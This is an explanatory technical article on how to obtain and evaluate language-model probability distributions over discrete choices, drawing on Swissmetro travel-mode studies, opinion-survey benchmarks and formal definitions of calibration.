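# Calibration of language-model probabilities over discrete choices: Jensen-Shannon divergence, cross-entropy and weighted F1

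## Language models as predictors of human choices

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. Researchers in transport, economics and opinion research use these models to predict which of a few options people will pick, by describing a person and a situation in words and asking the model for the choice. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often people choose each option. Researchers use several scores to measure calibration and the accuracy of single predictions, and these scores can rank the same models differently.

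Researchers can describe a traveller and the available options in a prompt, using ordinary sentences, and ask a language model what the traveller will do. For example, the traveller might be a 45-year-old in Switzerland who owns a car, earns more than 100,000 francs a year and has to make a 100-kilometre business trip. The train takes 140 minutes from door to door, costs 50 francs and leaves every hour. The car takes 105 minutes and costs 120 francs. The Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic-levitation railway, would take 70 minutes, cost 60 francs and leave every 20 minutes.

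Train, Swissmetro and car form the *choice set*, the small, fixed list of options from which the traveller picks exactly one. The list has to cover everything the traveller could do. For a person without a car, the choice set is only train and Swissmetro.

A model's prediction for this traveller can be a probability vector, with one non-negative number per option and a total of one. Researchers have several methods of getting these numbers from a model, and the methods do not always give the same results. Suppose the vector is 0.10 for the train, 0.55 for the Swissmetro and 0.35 for the car. The *top-1 pick* is the option with the highest probability, here the Swissmetro. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *TransMode-LLM*, likewise define a model's predicted travel mode as the one with the highest probability given the description of the trip.

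Reducing the vector to its top-1 pick throws information away. A model that gives the Swissmetro 0.98 and the other two options 0.01 each has the same top-1 pick as the model above, though it leaves almost no room for the car. *Entropy* measures how evenly a distribution is spread over its options:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the vector (0.10, 0.55, 0.35) the entropy is about 0.93, and for (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) it is about 0.11. With three options, entropy ranges from zero, when one option has all the probability, to ln 3 (about 1.10), when each option has a probability of one third. Entropy does not depend on which option gets which probability, so a model that swapped the probabilities of train and Swissmetro would have the same entropy but a different forecast.

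### One traveller and a population

The record of a traveller's choice names one option. Across a population, the *observed shares* are the fractions of people who picked each option. Liu, Li and Yin (2025), in *Aligning LLM with human travel choices*, tested their predictions on 400 recorded choices between train, Swissmetro and car. The observed shares were 6.0% for train (24 choices), 53.3% for Swissmetro (213) and 40.7% for car (163).

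*Predicted shares* are the fractions that a model implies for the same sample. One can compute them by averaging the probability vectors over all travellers, or by collecting one answer per traveller and counting. If 100 travellers all have the vector (0.10, 0.55, 0.35) for train, Swissmetro and car, averaging gives shares of 10%, 55% and 35%, while counting top-1 picks assigns all 100 travellers to Swissmetro.

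A model can predict the share of people choosing each option exactly and still be wrong about every individual. If one traveller takes the train and another drives, a model that predicts the car for the first and the train for the second has the shares right and both people wrong. Individual prediction also has a limit that does not apply to shares. Two travellers with the same age, income and trip may choose differently because of habits or tastes that no survey question captured. A model that predicts the same choice for both must be wrong about one of them, but a probability of one half for each option would match the pair's shares exactly.

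Transport planners mostly need the shares. According to the textbook chapter *Third Step of Four Step Modeling (Mode Choice Models)*, mode choice models aim to predict the share, or the absolute number, of trips by each mode. Planners use those numbers to work out how many trains to run and how much traffic a road has to carry. The Transportation Planning Board's *Comparing Transit Forecasts Made 20 Years Ago to Actual Ridership in 2010* (2013) gives an example from the Washington region. In 1994 the board's planners forecast 802,000 daily commuting trips by public transport for 2010. The actual total was 781,000, so the forecast was less than 3% too high, regardless of which commuters made the trips.

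Predictions of people's choices are most needed for services that do not exist yet. In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden recalled how he set out in the early 1970s to forecast demand for BART, the electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. He wanted a rigorous test of the statistical choice models he had developed. Researchers fitted such models to workers surveyed before the service began, then compared the predicted share for each mode of travel with the share among workers surveyed afterwards.

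The share of respondents choosing each option also matters in survey pilots. Before paying for thousands of interviews, a survey team may want to know whether answers to a question will be spread across the options or concentrated on one. A model that reproduced the shares could help with this, even if it could not predict who would give which answer. Liu and colleagues cite rising survey costs and growing non-response bias as two of the reasons researchers are interested in simulated respondents.

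A travel app that recommends one option has to suit the individual user, so accurate shares across all users are not enough. Alsaleh and Farooq (2025), in *Towards Locally Deployable Fine-Tuned Causal Large Language Models for Mode Choice Behaviour*, conclude that recommendation calls for a model with high individual accuracy, and market forecasting for one that reproduces shares well. Liu and colleagues argue that when two models predict individuals about equally well, the one with more accurate shares is generally better for travel demand work.

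### The Swissmetro survey

The 400 test choices come from a late-1990s survey about the Swissmetro, a planned system of trains that would run at up to 500 kilometres per hour in a partial vacuum and link St. Gallen, Zurich, Bern, Lausanne and Geneva. Since nobody could ride the Swissmetro, records of past trips could not show who would use it. The survey team therefore asked people to choose between hypothetical trips, a method that transport researchers call *stated preference*. Data on trips that people actually made are called *revealed preference* data.

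*The acceptance of modal innovation* (Bierlaire, Axhausen and Abay, 2001) describes how the survey team recruited respondents. Interviewers approached 470 rail passengers on trains between St. Gallen and Geneva in March 1998 and obtained 435 usable interviews. To find drivers, the team used video recorders on the motorways, which captured 10,529 relevant licence plates. It mailed 9,658 letters to the owners and received 1,758 replies. Of these drivers, 1,070 completed the first questionnaire and agreed to a second, which produced 770 usable responses. *Swissmetro* (Antonini, Gioia and colleagues, 2007), the description that accompanies the data file, gives slightly different counts of 441 rail and 750 road respondents.

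Each respondent faced nine choice situations, which software generated from a trip the person was making or had recently made. The options were rail, Swissmetro and, for car owners only, the car. Each option had a travel time and a cost, and rail and Swissmetro also had a headway, the interval between departures. The team set the Swissmetro fare at 1.2 times the rail fare and the cost of driving at 1.20 francs per kilometre. The prices in the example of the 45-year-old traveller follow these rules.

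The observed shares describe how a particular group of travellers answered hypothetical questions, and a different mix of travellers or prices would have produced different shares. In the test set of Liu and colleagues, 85% of the records come from men and 78.2% from people in the survey's car-user group. If a model matched the observed shares in this sample exactly, that would not show that it could forecast how the Swiss would travel if the line opened. Nine answers from one person also carry less information than one answer each from nine people.

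The Swissmetro data still have clear advantages for comparing models, because the choice set is small, the options have explicit times and costs, and many researchers have already fitted statistical models to the same file. Stated-preference surveys also remain in use. For example, Schmid, Ruyssen and colleagues (2026) report 93,935 choice observations in the raw data of the 2025 Swiss survey. The Swissmetro file is popular, and both it and papers about it are public, so a language model may have seen the data or descriptions of the results during training.

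### Two studies of travel choice

Both travel studies rely on models that can follow a request in a prompt, an ability that usually comes from instruction tuning. After a model has learned from general text, instruction tuning trains it further on examples that pair an instruction with a suitable response. This teaches the model to answer a question rather than just continue the text, and it can also change how the model divides probability among the possible answers.

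Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. They kept only the Swissmetro choice situations that offered all three modes, which left 1,004 respondents and 9,036 recorded choices. Their method gives the model a *persona*, a short description of what a traveller cares about, along with the usual facts about the person and the trip.

Liu and colleagues built the personas by showing GPT-4o all nine choices made by each of 250 respondents. The model then rated from 1 to 10 how much each person valued travel time, cost, flexibility, habit, comfort and trip purpose. A new traveller has no such history, so the method draws one of the 250 personas, using a function that assigns each a probability based on the traveller's gender, age, income and membership of the train-user or car-user group. The researchers fitted this function to 200 further choices, raising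 the probability of personas that had led GPT-4o to the option the person chose. Two travellers with identical descriptions can therefore receive different personas and end up with different predicted modes.

For each of the 400 test choices, GPT-4o received the traveller's description, the three options and a persona, and predicted one mode. A program extracted the name of the mode from the reply. Liu and colleagues compared the results with those of GPT-4o without personas, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and with a simpler scheme that draws a persona at random from the traveller's own demographic group. They also included a multinomial logit model, the standard statistical model of the field. It computes a value Vᵢ for each option from its time, cost and other attributes, and turns the values into probabilities:

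P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Alsaleh and Farooq tested 11 smaller open models, which anyone can download and run, on Swissmetro and two other datasets. The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Brightwater survey asked 159 future residents of a new development in Mississauga, Canada, how they would travel to nearby destinations in different seasons and weather. Each situation offered four of the survey's roughly ten modes of travel. The London dataset records trips people actually made and the alternatives available to them at the time. Brightwater is the only one of the three datasets that is not public, so its results are less likely to reflect data a model saw in training.

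Alsaleh and Farooq tested each model on every dataset with three kinds of prompt: one without examples, one with five randomly selected examples of other people's choices, and one with five examples from travellers and trips similar to the test case. They also varied whether the model had to give its reasons before answering, and ran each version at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness enters the model's output. Eleven models, three datasets, three kinds of prompt, two answer styles and two temperatures make 396 configurations. Each was run on 200 test cases, for a total of 79,200 predictions.

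Alsaleh and Farooq then fine-tuned one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, on several thousand Swissmetro examples and named the result LiTransMC. Each example paired a description of a traveller and a trip with the mode the traveller had chosen. The training adjusted the model only for its errors on the answer, not on the description. They held back a tenth of the examples and kept the version of the model that best predicted the individual choices in them. They did not use the 200 test cases for training or for selecting the model.

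The two designs differ, but both record a single answer for each traveller in the test set. An option's predicted share is the number of answers that name it divided by the number of test cases. Alsaleh and Farooq give this calculation as a formula, and they use "distributional calibration" to mean the agreement between predicted and observed shares. Liu and colleagues estimate persona probabilities, and the training of LiTransMC uses probabilities to adjust the model, but neither study asks a model how likely each option is for a given traveller and then scores those probabilities against what people did.

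For the 45-year-old on the business trip, the record would therefore contain only the word "Swissmetro", whether the model had given that option a probability of 0.55 or 0.98. At a temperature above zero, it might contain "car" instead, because the output is partly random and isn't always the most probable option. Counting many such answers can show that a model predicts the Swissmetro for too many people, but not whether about 55% of the travellers to whom it gives a 55% chance of taking the Swissmetro would actually take it.

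## Three ways to obtain a probability distribution from a language model

Both travel studies recorded one answer per traveller, but the same kind of model can give a full distribution over the choice set. A researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels, collect many answers and count them, or ask the model to state a percentage for each option. Obtaining the distribution is called elicitation, and the same model can look well calibrated under one method and badly calibrated under another.

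### Token probabilities

Tokens are the pieces of text to which a language model assigns probabilities. They can be words, parts of words or single characters. For the 45-year-old traveller, a researcher could label the train A, the Swissmetro B and the car C, ask for a single letter, and read the probabilities of the three letters at the point where the answer begins. Suppose they are 0.09, 0.495 and 0.315. The remaining 0.10 belongs to tokens that name no option, such as the first word of a full sentence. Dividing each label's probability by the sum for all the labels gives a distribution over the choice set:

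p(i) = P(labelᵢ) / Σⱼ P(labelⱼ)

The sum here is 0.90, so the *token probabilities* are 0.10 for the train, 0.55 for the Swissmetro and 0.35 for the car.

The division hides how much probability went to other tokens. This does little harm if they had 10%, but if the labels together had only 5%, the three numbers would describe a kind of answer that the model almost never gives. The first token can also point to a different option from the one in the model's written reply. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the written answers were less sensitive to the order of the options when the two disagreed.

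Reading token probabilities directly takes only one run of the model and has no sampling noise, but commercial services rarely expose these probabilities, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. The method also works best when each option's label is a single token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing a distribution over 300 American airports this way would take 300 to 900 runs, because an airport code can be several tokens long. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of each label also depends on that reasoning.

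### Option labels and their order

Token probabilities are assigned to the answer letters, and a model may favour a letter whatever option it stands for. Suppose that without this preference a model would give the traveller probabilities of 0.10 for the train, 0.55 for the Swissmetro and 0.35 for the car, but that whichever option is labelled A gets double weight. With the train as A, the probabilities become 0.18, 0.50 and 0.32, in the same order. With the Swissmetro as A, they are 0.06, 0.71 and 0.23. With the car as A, they are 0.07, 0.41 and 0.52, which changes the top-1 pick from the Swissmetro to the car.

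The usual remedy is to ask the question several times with the labels reassigned, match each probability to its option, and average the results. In the example, the average is 0.11, 0.54 and 0.35, close to the undistorted prediction. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) applies this to questions with two options, using both possible assignments of letters. It also keeps the separate results, which show how large the label effect was. PriDe, a correction that needs less computation, estimates the model's preference for each letter from a small number of questions with reordered options, then removes that preference from the predictions for the remaining questions.

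If a model always answered "A", averaging over all assignments of letters to options would give every option an equal share. The result would contain no information about travellers, though it might look like a cautious forecast.

Estimates of these effects vary widely. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found performance gaps of roughly 13% to 85% when they reordered the options of multiple-choice questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average survey response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, in favour of options later in the list.

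More recent models often answer more consistently. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 82.7% of question-model pairs gave the same answer in all 33 draws, 12 of which had the options in reverse order. GPT-5 mini was an exception. The order of options shifted its answers by up to 23.3 percentage points towards the last option when the question called for yes or no, and by 15.8 points towards the first when it had to restate its view in its own words. A correction estimated for one model or form of question may therefore not suit another.

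### Repeated sampling

A researcher without access to token probabilities can ask the model the same question many times and calculate the share of each answer. If the model answers with a single label at a temperature of 1, these shares approach its token probabilities as the number of calls grows. They also include any bias the model has towards a label or position.

Temperatures other than 1 change the distribution. At temperature T, each option's probability is proportional to p(i) raised to the power 1/T. A temperature of 0.5, one of the two settings that Alsaleh and Farooq used, squares the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. The traveller's 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35 would become 0.02, 0.70 and 0.28. At a temperature of zero, every answer would be "Swissmetro". Temperature doesn't change the top-1 pick, but it can change the predicted shares substantially.

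Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether repeated calls to GPT-4o could reproduce a distribution given in the prompt. They measured the error with the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance is zero when two distributions are identical and one when they have no option in common. In one test, the prompt asked for answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. GPT-4o returned A in all 200 calls, a distance of ½ (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30 from the target. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, the model switched to B, so it responded to the instruction but could not produce the requested mixture.

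Raising the temperature could not fix this. For some targets, the log-probabilities of the two leading answers differed by 14 or more, which made the first answer over a million times as likely as the second. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2.

Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared three small open models with their instruction-tuned versions on five target distributions. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The untuned models also missed some of the targets.

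A model that always gives the same answer for a description of a person leaves out the disagreement among people who fit that description. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o opinion questions using personas made up of six demographic attributes. For 57% of the persona-question pairs they repeated, all 50 calls gave the same answer.

Another way to sample is to request many answers in a single call, for example a string of 30 letters beginning "BBCABCB". This is cheaper than making a separate call for each answer, and a model that gives the same answer in every separate call may still write a varied string. But the letters are not independent draws, because the model conditions each letter on the earlier ones and can even out the proportions as it goes. A string of 30 also gives only a rough estimate of the shares, since each letter counts for 3.3 percentage points.

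### Verbalized distributions

To obtain a *verbalized distribution*, the researcher asks the model to write a percentage for each option. For the traveller, the researcher might ask "What percentage of people like this would choose each mode?", and the model might answer 10% for the train, 55% for the Swissmetro and 35% for the car. This method takes one call, works with any model that returns text and can handle a choice set with hundreds of options.

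A model can also be asked what percentage of a group of travellers would choose each option, rather than what one traveller would do. The percentages are generated text, and nothing in the model's design forces them to match its token probabilities. They may not add up to 100, or they may include an option that is not on the list, so researchers often have to clean and rescale them.

Repeating the same request can produce different percentages. When Huang, Diggans and colleagues asked for distributions over destination airports, the most likely destinations stabilized after a few calls, while the less likely ones kept changing. The order of the 300 airports in the prompt also affected the results. Across 15 random orders, measures such as the number of destinations and the highest probability varied by about 10% on average. A study that relies on verbalized distributions therefore needs several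 calls and more than one order of the options.

### A comparison on opinion surveys

Much of the recent work builds on *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared token probabilities, 30-answer sequences and verbalized distributions. The first test used a biased coin. The prompt stated the coin's probability of landing heads and asked the model to simulate a flip, so a well-calibrated model would assign that probability to the token for heads. The token probabilities were far from the stated probability, but the results were much closer when the model wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

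The coin test cannot show whether a model can predict people's answers, because the prompt contains the right answer and the model can mostly copy it. To test prediction, Meister and colleagues used three sets of survey questions with known distributions of human answers. Two covered opinions in the United States and around the world. For the third, they asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats, and sometimes also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions.

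The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' distributions and people's answers. Lower is better, and a dash means Meister and colleagues did not report a result.

| Model | Verbalized distribution | 30-answer sequence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
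| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Verbalized distributions were the most accurate for every model. GPT-4's token probabilities were less accurate than a uniform distribution because they put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Meister and colleagues call the percentage difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. GPT-4's distance was 21% higher when it wrote a sequence than when it stated the distribution, and Claude Opus's was 44% higher.

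Part of that gap comes from the short sequence, since even 30 answers drawn at random from the true distribution would have had an average distance of 0.115 from it. Sampling error cannot explain the much larger gap for GPT-4's token probabilities, but much of that gap came from overconfidence. Raising the temperature to flatten the probabilities cut the distance from 0.550 to 0.273, close to the result for the sequence. The reduced distance is somewhat optimistic, because Meister and colleagues chose the temperature using the same human answers they scored the model against. For Llama 3 70B, the same procedure only reduced the distance from 0.495 to 0.469, so its token probabilities must also have favoured the wrong options.

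Verbalized distributions have kept their advantage in newer models. Jang and colleagues used 100 American opinion questions to compare GPT-4o's verbalized distributions with the usual method of giving the model 100 personas and counting one answer from each. The total variation distance was 0.22 for the verbalized distributions and 0.46 for the counted answers. The advantage remained when they matched the personas to the people who had answered each question. *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine responses in psychology experiments, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's verbalized distributions were closer to people's responses than ten sampled answers were in the vast majority of experiments.

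### When the methods disagree about the likeliest option

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found that a model's verbalized distribution and its token probabilities often have different top answers. They asked three open models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, in which people in 66 countries and regions answer the same questions. The top answers matched for only 56% to 68% of the questions, depending on the model and on whether the prompt named a country. Excessive confidence alone can't explain the mismatches, because it would leave the order of the options intact. Flattening the distribution would correct excessive confidence, but it wouldn't change the top answer.

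Neither method was consistently better at identifying people's most common answer. When the prompt named a country, the top answers from the two methods were about equally close to people's most common answer on the answer scale. The stated distributions had a more realistic spread, though they were slightly too even. Entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.77 for people's answers, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated distributions and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities.

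The prompts differed as well. For the token probabilities, the researchers asked the model to simulate an answer from a group and reply with one character. For the stated distribution, they asked how the group's answers would be distributed, based on the model's understanding of how people respond. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the prompts rather than from the method of obtaining the distribution.

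Liu, Kaneko and Chu also proposed a weighted average of the two distributions:

p = w · p(token) + (1 − w) · p(verbalized)

The weight w was chosen to keep the average close to the stated distribution, with a penalty if its top answer differed from that of the token probabilities. Across six models and three surveys, the top answer matched that of the token probabilities on 71.6% of questions for the stated distributions and 95.6% for the average. The distance from people's answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338, so the stated distributions are better for only predicting survey results. The average is useful if the distribution must also reflect how the model answers.

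### One destination or thirty-five

Single answers and stated distributions can differ greatly when the choice set is large. In a pilot test, Huang, Diggans and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly. At a temperature of 0.2, the model named Chicago O'Hare in all 300 single answers. At 1.0, it named O'Hare in 97% of them and Midway, which is also in Chicago, in the other 3%. Its stated distributions covered 35 airports at 0.2 and 34 at 1.0.

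The researchers compared the two methods using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in the form they used runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence was 0.64 at the lower temperature and 0.61 at the higher one. They had no data on where real travellers went, so they could not check whether the stated distribution was accurate. The comparison does show that single answers would be useless for estimating demand for most destinations, since travellers from Indianapolis do not all fly to Chicago.

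Stated distributions also depended heavily on the model. Huang, Diggans and colleagues obtained them from nine open models and found large differences even between Llama models of different sizes. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the personas. The detail and stability of one model's distribution are therefore weak evidence that it is right.

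### Models trained on human behaviour

Verbalized distributions are not better for every model. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models alongside models that other researchers had trained further on records of human behaviour. The tasks included economic games, personality surveys and inferring people's traits. For nine of these tasks, the paper compared human responses with two kinds of prediction, one built from many individual answers and the other stated directly by the model. It used the Wasserstein distance, which counts an error as larger when the predicted answer is further from the true one on the scale.

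Most general-purpose models did better when they stated the distribution. For the opening move in the games, Claude Opus 5's distance fell from 26.7 with individual answers to 8.9 with stated distributions. The distance for Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, rose from 16.9 to 32.3. Centaur-70B ranked second of all the models with individual answers and last with stated distributions.

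Huang, Xie and colleagues conclude that behaviour-trained models tend to do better when sampled for individual answers. Their task-level results clearly support this only for Centaur, which did better on all nine tasks when sampled. The three other behaviour-trained models with both kinds of result did better when sampled on three, five and five tasks. Training on people's individual choices may have made Centaur better at sampling but worse at describing a population, but one model is not enough to establish that.

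The two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 across all the models. Models that were good at one kind of prediction were therefore often good at the other, but a score for stated distributions could not replace a score based on sampled answers.

### Which distribution belongs to the model

Researchers disagree about which of these distributions should count as the model's own. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses stated distributions because token probabilities were poorly calibrated and not available for every model. *Speak vs. Know*, by the same three researchers, argues that a stated distribution only shows what a model has learned about a group. It also argues that a good score does not describe the model if the distribution's top answer is one the model would not give when asked to answer as a member of that group. A stated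 distribution can also score well just because it is spread evenly across the answers, which helps to explain why one model appeared to match opinion in Mongolia unusually well.

An older argument for using token probabilities comes from linguistics. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Hu and Levy asked models to judge pieces of language and compared the judgments with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. The two differed systematically, and Hu and Levy concluded that asking a model is no substitute for measuring its probabilities. However, they were studying how models process language, whereas a transport planner wants to know how travellers behave and can check a model's stated forecast against their actual choices, however the model produced it.

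There is more reason to keep the two apart in simulations, where a program gives the model the role of one person after another and records what each does. A model may describe a population well and still simulate it badly. *Bias Cascade* (2026) found a similar gap in social experiments, where models were better at judging what effect a treatment would have on people than at reproducing that effect through simulated participants. GLM-5.3, the strongest model in the study, scored 0.847 for judgment and 0.453 for simulation.

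A simulation does not have to use the model's own sampling. Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for the distribution and then drawing each person's choice from it with an ordinary random number generator. The stated distribution then determines what the simulated people do, even if the model would have answered differently by itself. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains models to sample from the distributions they state. The distribution to test is therefore the one the application will use.

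The elicitation method can reverse the ranking of two models. Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo when both models stated their distributions (distances of 0.229 and 0.291), but less accurate when measured by token probabilities (0.550 and 0.455). Neither comparison shows which model is better calibrated in general. A calibration score applies to the combination of a model and an elicitation method, including the prompt wording, option order, temperature and number of answers. The models in the two Swissmetro studies might have produced quite different shares if the researchers had asked for percentages.

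## What it means for choice probabilities to be calibrated

"Calibrated" can describe a model's predicted shares for a whole sample, the probability it gives its top choice, or its probabilities for each person. A model can be calibrated in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose 1,000 people choose between the train (option A) and the car (option B). Half live in a town, where 90% take the train and 10% drive. The other half live in villages, where 10% take the train and 90% drive. Overall, half take the train and half drive. All we know about each person is where they live.

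Three predictors give each person a probability vector, with the train first:

- The correct predictor gives town residents (0.9, 0.1) and villagers (0.1, 0.9).
- The even predictor gives everyone (0.5, 0.5).
- The swapped predictor gives town residents (0.1, 0.9) and villagers (0.9, 0.1).

For each predictor, the average of the 1,000 vectors is 50% train and 50% car, which equals the observed shares. Top-1 accuracy is 0.9 for the correct predictor, 0.1 for the swapped one, and 0.5 for the even one if ties are split at random.

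### Five conditions

In the formulas below, X is a person's description, Y is the option the person chose, and pₖ(X) is the predicted probability of option k. E is an average over people, P is a fraction of people, and "|" means "among those with".

*Matching overall shares* is the weakest condition. The average predicted probability of each option must equal the fraction of people who chose it:

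E[pₖ(X)] = P(Y = k)

*Matching subgroup shares* requires the same equality within every group g on a chosen list:

E[pₖ(X) | g] = P(Y = k | g)

If the groups are town residents and villagers, the even predictor fails because it predicts that 50% of town residents take the train, when 90% do. The swapped predictor is further off, predicting 10%. Whether a predictor fails depends on how people are grouped. If the groups were men and women, and half of each lived in the town, all three predictors could match both groups' shares.

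*Confidence calibration* concerns only the top-1 pick. A predictor's confidence is the probability it gives to that pick. Among all cases with confidence c, the pick must be right in a fraction c:

P(Y = top-1 pick | confidence = c) = c

The correct predictor is calibrated because it has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. The even predictor, which gives both choices a probability of 0.5, is also calibrated. The swapped predictor is not, because it has a confidence of 0.9 but is right only 10% of the time.

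*Full calibration* applies to the whole vector. Among all the people who receive the vector v, the options must occur in the proportions v:

P(Y = k | p(X) = v) = vₖ

The even predictor passes again, since it gives everyone (0.5, 0.5) and half of them take the train. The swapped predictor fails, since it gives 500 people a 10% chance of taking the train and 450 of them take it.

*Exact case probabilities* are the strongest condition. For every description x, the prediction must equal the true probability of each choice:

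pₖ(x) = P(Y = k | X = x)

Only the correct predictor meets this condition, and only for the information in the example. Town residents with and without a car probably have different chances of taking the train, so if the descriptions also recorded car ownership, 0.9 would no longer be exact for either group.

| | Correct | Even | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches overall shares | yes | yes | yes |
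| Matches town and village shares | yes | no | no |
| Confidence calibration | yes | yes | no |
| Full calibration | yes | yes | no |
| Exact case probabilities | yes | no | no |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

### Which conditions imply others

Exact case probabilities imply full calibration. If each person's vector equals their true probabilities, the people who receive a given vector v will, on average, choose in the proportions v. Full calibration implies confidence calibration, which concerns only the largest entry of each vector. It also implies that overall shares match, because proportions that are right for the group receiving each vector are right for the whole sample.

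If the probabilities for each case are exact, they also give the right shares in any subgroup that the descriptions identify. If the subgroups cover everyone and the shares are right in each one, the overall shares are right too. These results apply to shares computed by averaging the probabilities and, apart from sampling error, to shares of answers drawn from them. They do not apply to shares computed by counting each case's most probable answer (its top-1 pick).

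None of these implications works in reverse. The swapped predictor matches the overall shares and meets no other condition in the table.

The even predictor shows that full calibration does not imply correct shares within subgroups. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues point out in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) that any model that always predicts the overall shares is fully calibrated. More generally, sorting people into groups by any rule and giving everyone their group's observed shares produces a calibrated forecast. The rule determines how informative the forecast is. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery therefore recommend in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007) that forecasts be as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while remaining calibrated. In the example, the correct and even predictors are both calibrated, but the correct one is sharper.

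Matching subgroup shares does not imply confidence calibration or full calibration. Suppose a predictor gives a randomly chosen half of the town residents a probability of 1.0 for the train and the other half 0.8, and does the same with the car in the villages. The average is 0.9 in each place, which matches the actual shares. But the top-1 pick is right 90% of the time whether the confidence is 1.0 or 0.8. A language model could have this fault if irrelevant details in the prompt changed its probabilities.

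Confidence calibration alone does not guarantee that a model predicts the right overall share for each option. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, describe a model that diagnoses disease 1 in half of all patients and disease 2 in the other half, always with a confidence of 0.6. The first diagnosis is right for 20% of the patients who receive it and the second for 100%, so the average accuracy is 0.6, which matches the confidence. If these are the only two diseases, the model predicts shares of 50% each, while the true shares are 10% and 90%. The example contradicts Vaicenavicius and colleagues' statement that confidence calibration and full calibration are equivalent when there are only two options.

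Gupta and Ramdas propose checking confidence separately for each predicted option, which would reveal the error in this example. They found a milder version of the problem in a real image classifier. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy was close to the average confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted category and about 0.9 for another.

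With three or more options, a model can pass a separate calibration check for each option and still give miscalibrated probability vectors. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a model that predicts each of the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 equally often. Options given a probability of 0.6 occur 60% of the time, and the same holds for 0.3 and 0.1. But among cases with the vector (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the options occur in the proportions 0, 0.7 and 0.3. If the options were train, Swissmetro and car, the model would predict that 10% of this group took the train when nobody did.

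### Combining conditions

The even predictor would fail if it had to be fully calibrated in the town and the villages separately. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced this stricter requirement, called multicalibration. Its motivating example is a population in which an event is certain for half the people and impossible for the rest. Predicting a probability of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated overall, but not within either group.

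Multicalibration can be hard to achieve when there are many subgroups. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) studied a less demanding combination for predictions with two possible outcomes. The average predicted probability must match the actual share of outcomes in every subgroup (multiaccuracy), and the predictor must be calibrated over the whole population, but it need not be calibrated within each subgroup.

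They proved that the top-1 picks of such a predictor are at least as accurate as the best rule in the collection that defines the subgroups. In the travel example, the rule "train for town residents, car for villagers" is right 90% of the time. Any predictor that matches the shares in both places and is calibrated overall therefore has a top-1 accuracy of at least 90%. Matching subgroup shares alone gives a much weaker guarantee.

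### What data can show

The exact probability of an individual's choice is usually impossible to verify, because each person makes a given choice only once. Gupta and Ramdas compare the problem to a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can tell from one day whether 70% was right, but one can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days with that forecast.

The same check is difficult for whole vectors, since few cases receive exactly the same one. Gupta and Ramdas consider full calibration infeasible to verify with as few as four or five options. Most researchers check only confidence, and group cases with similar values into bins. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of cases nₘ in each bin m out of N in total:

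ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

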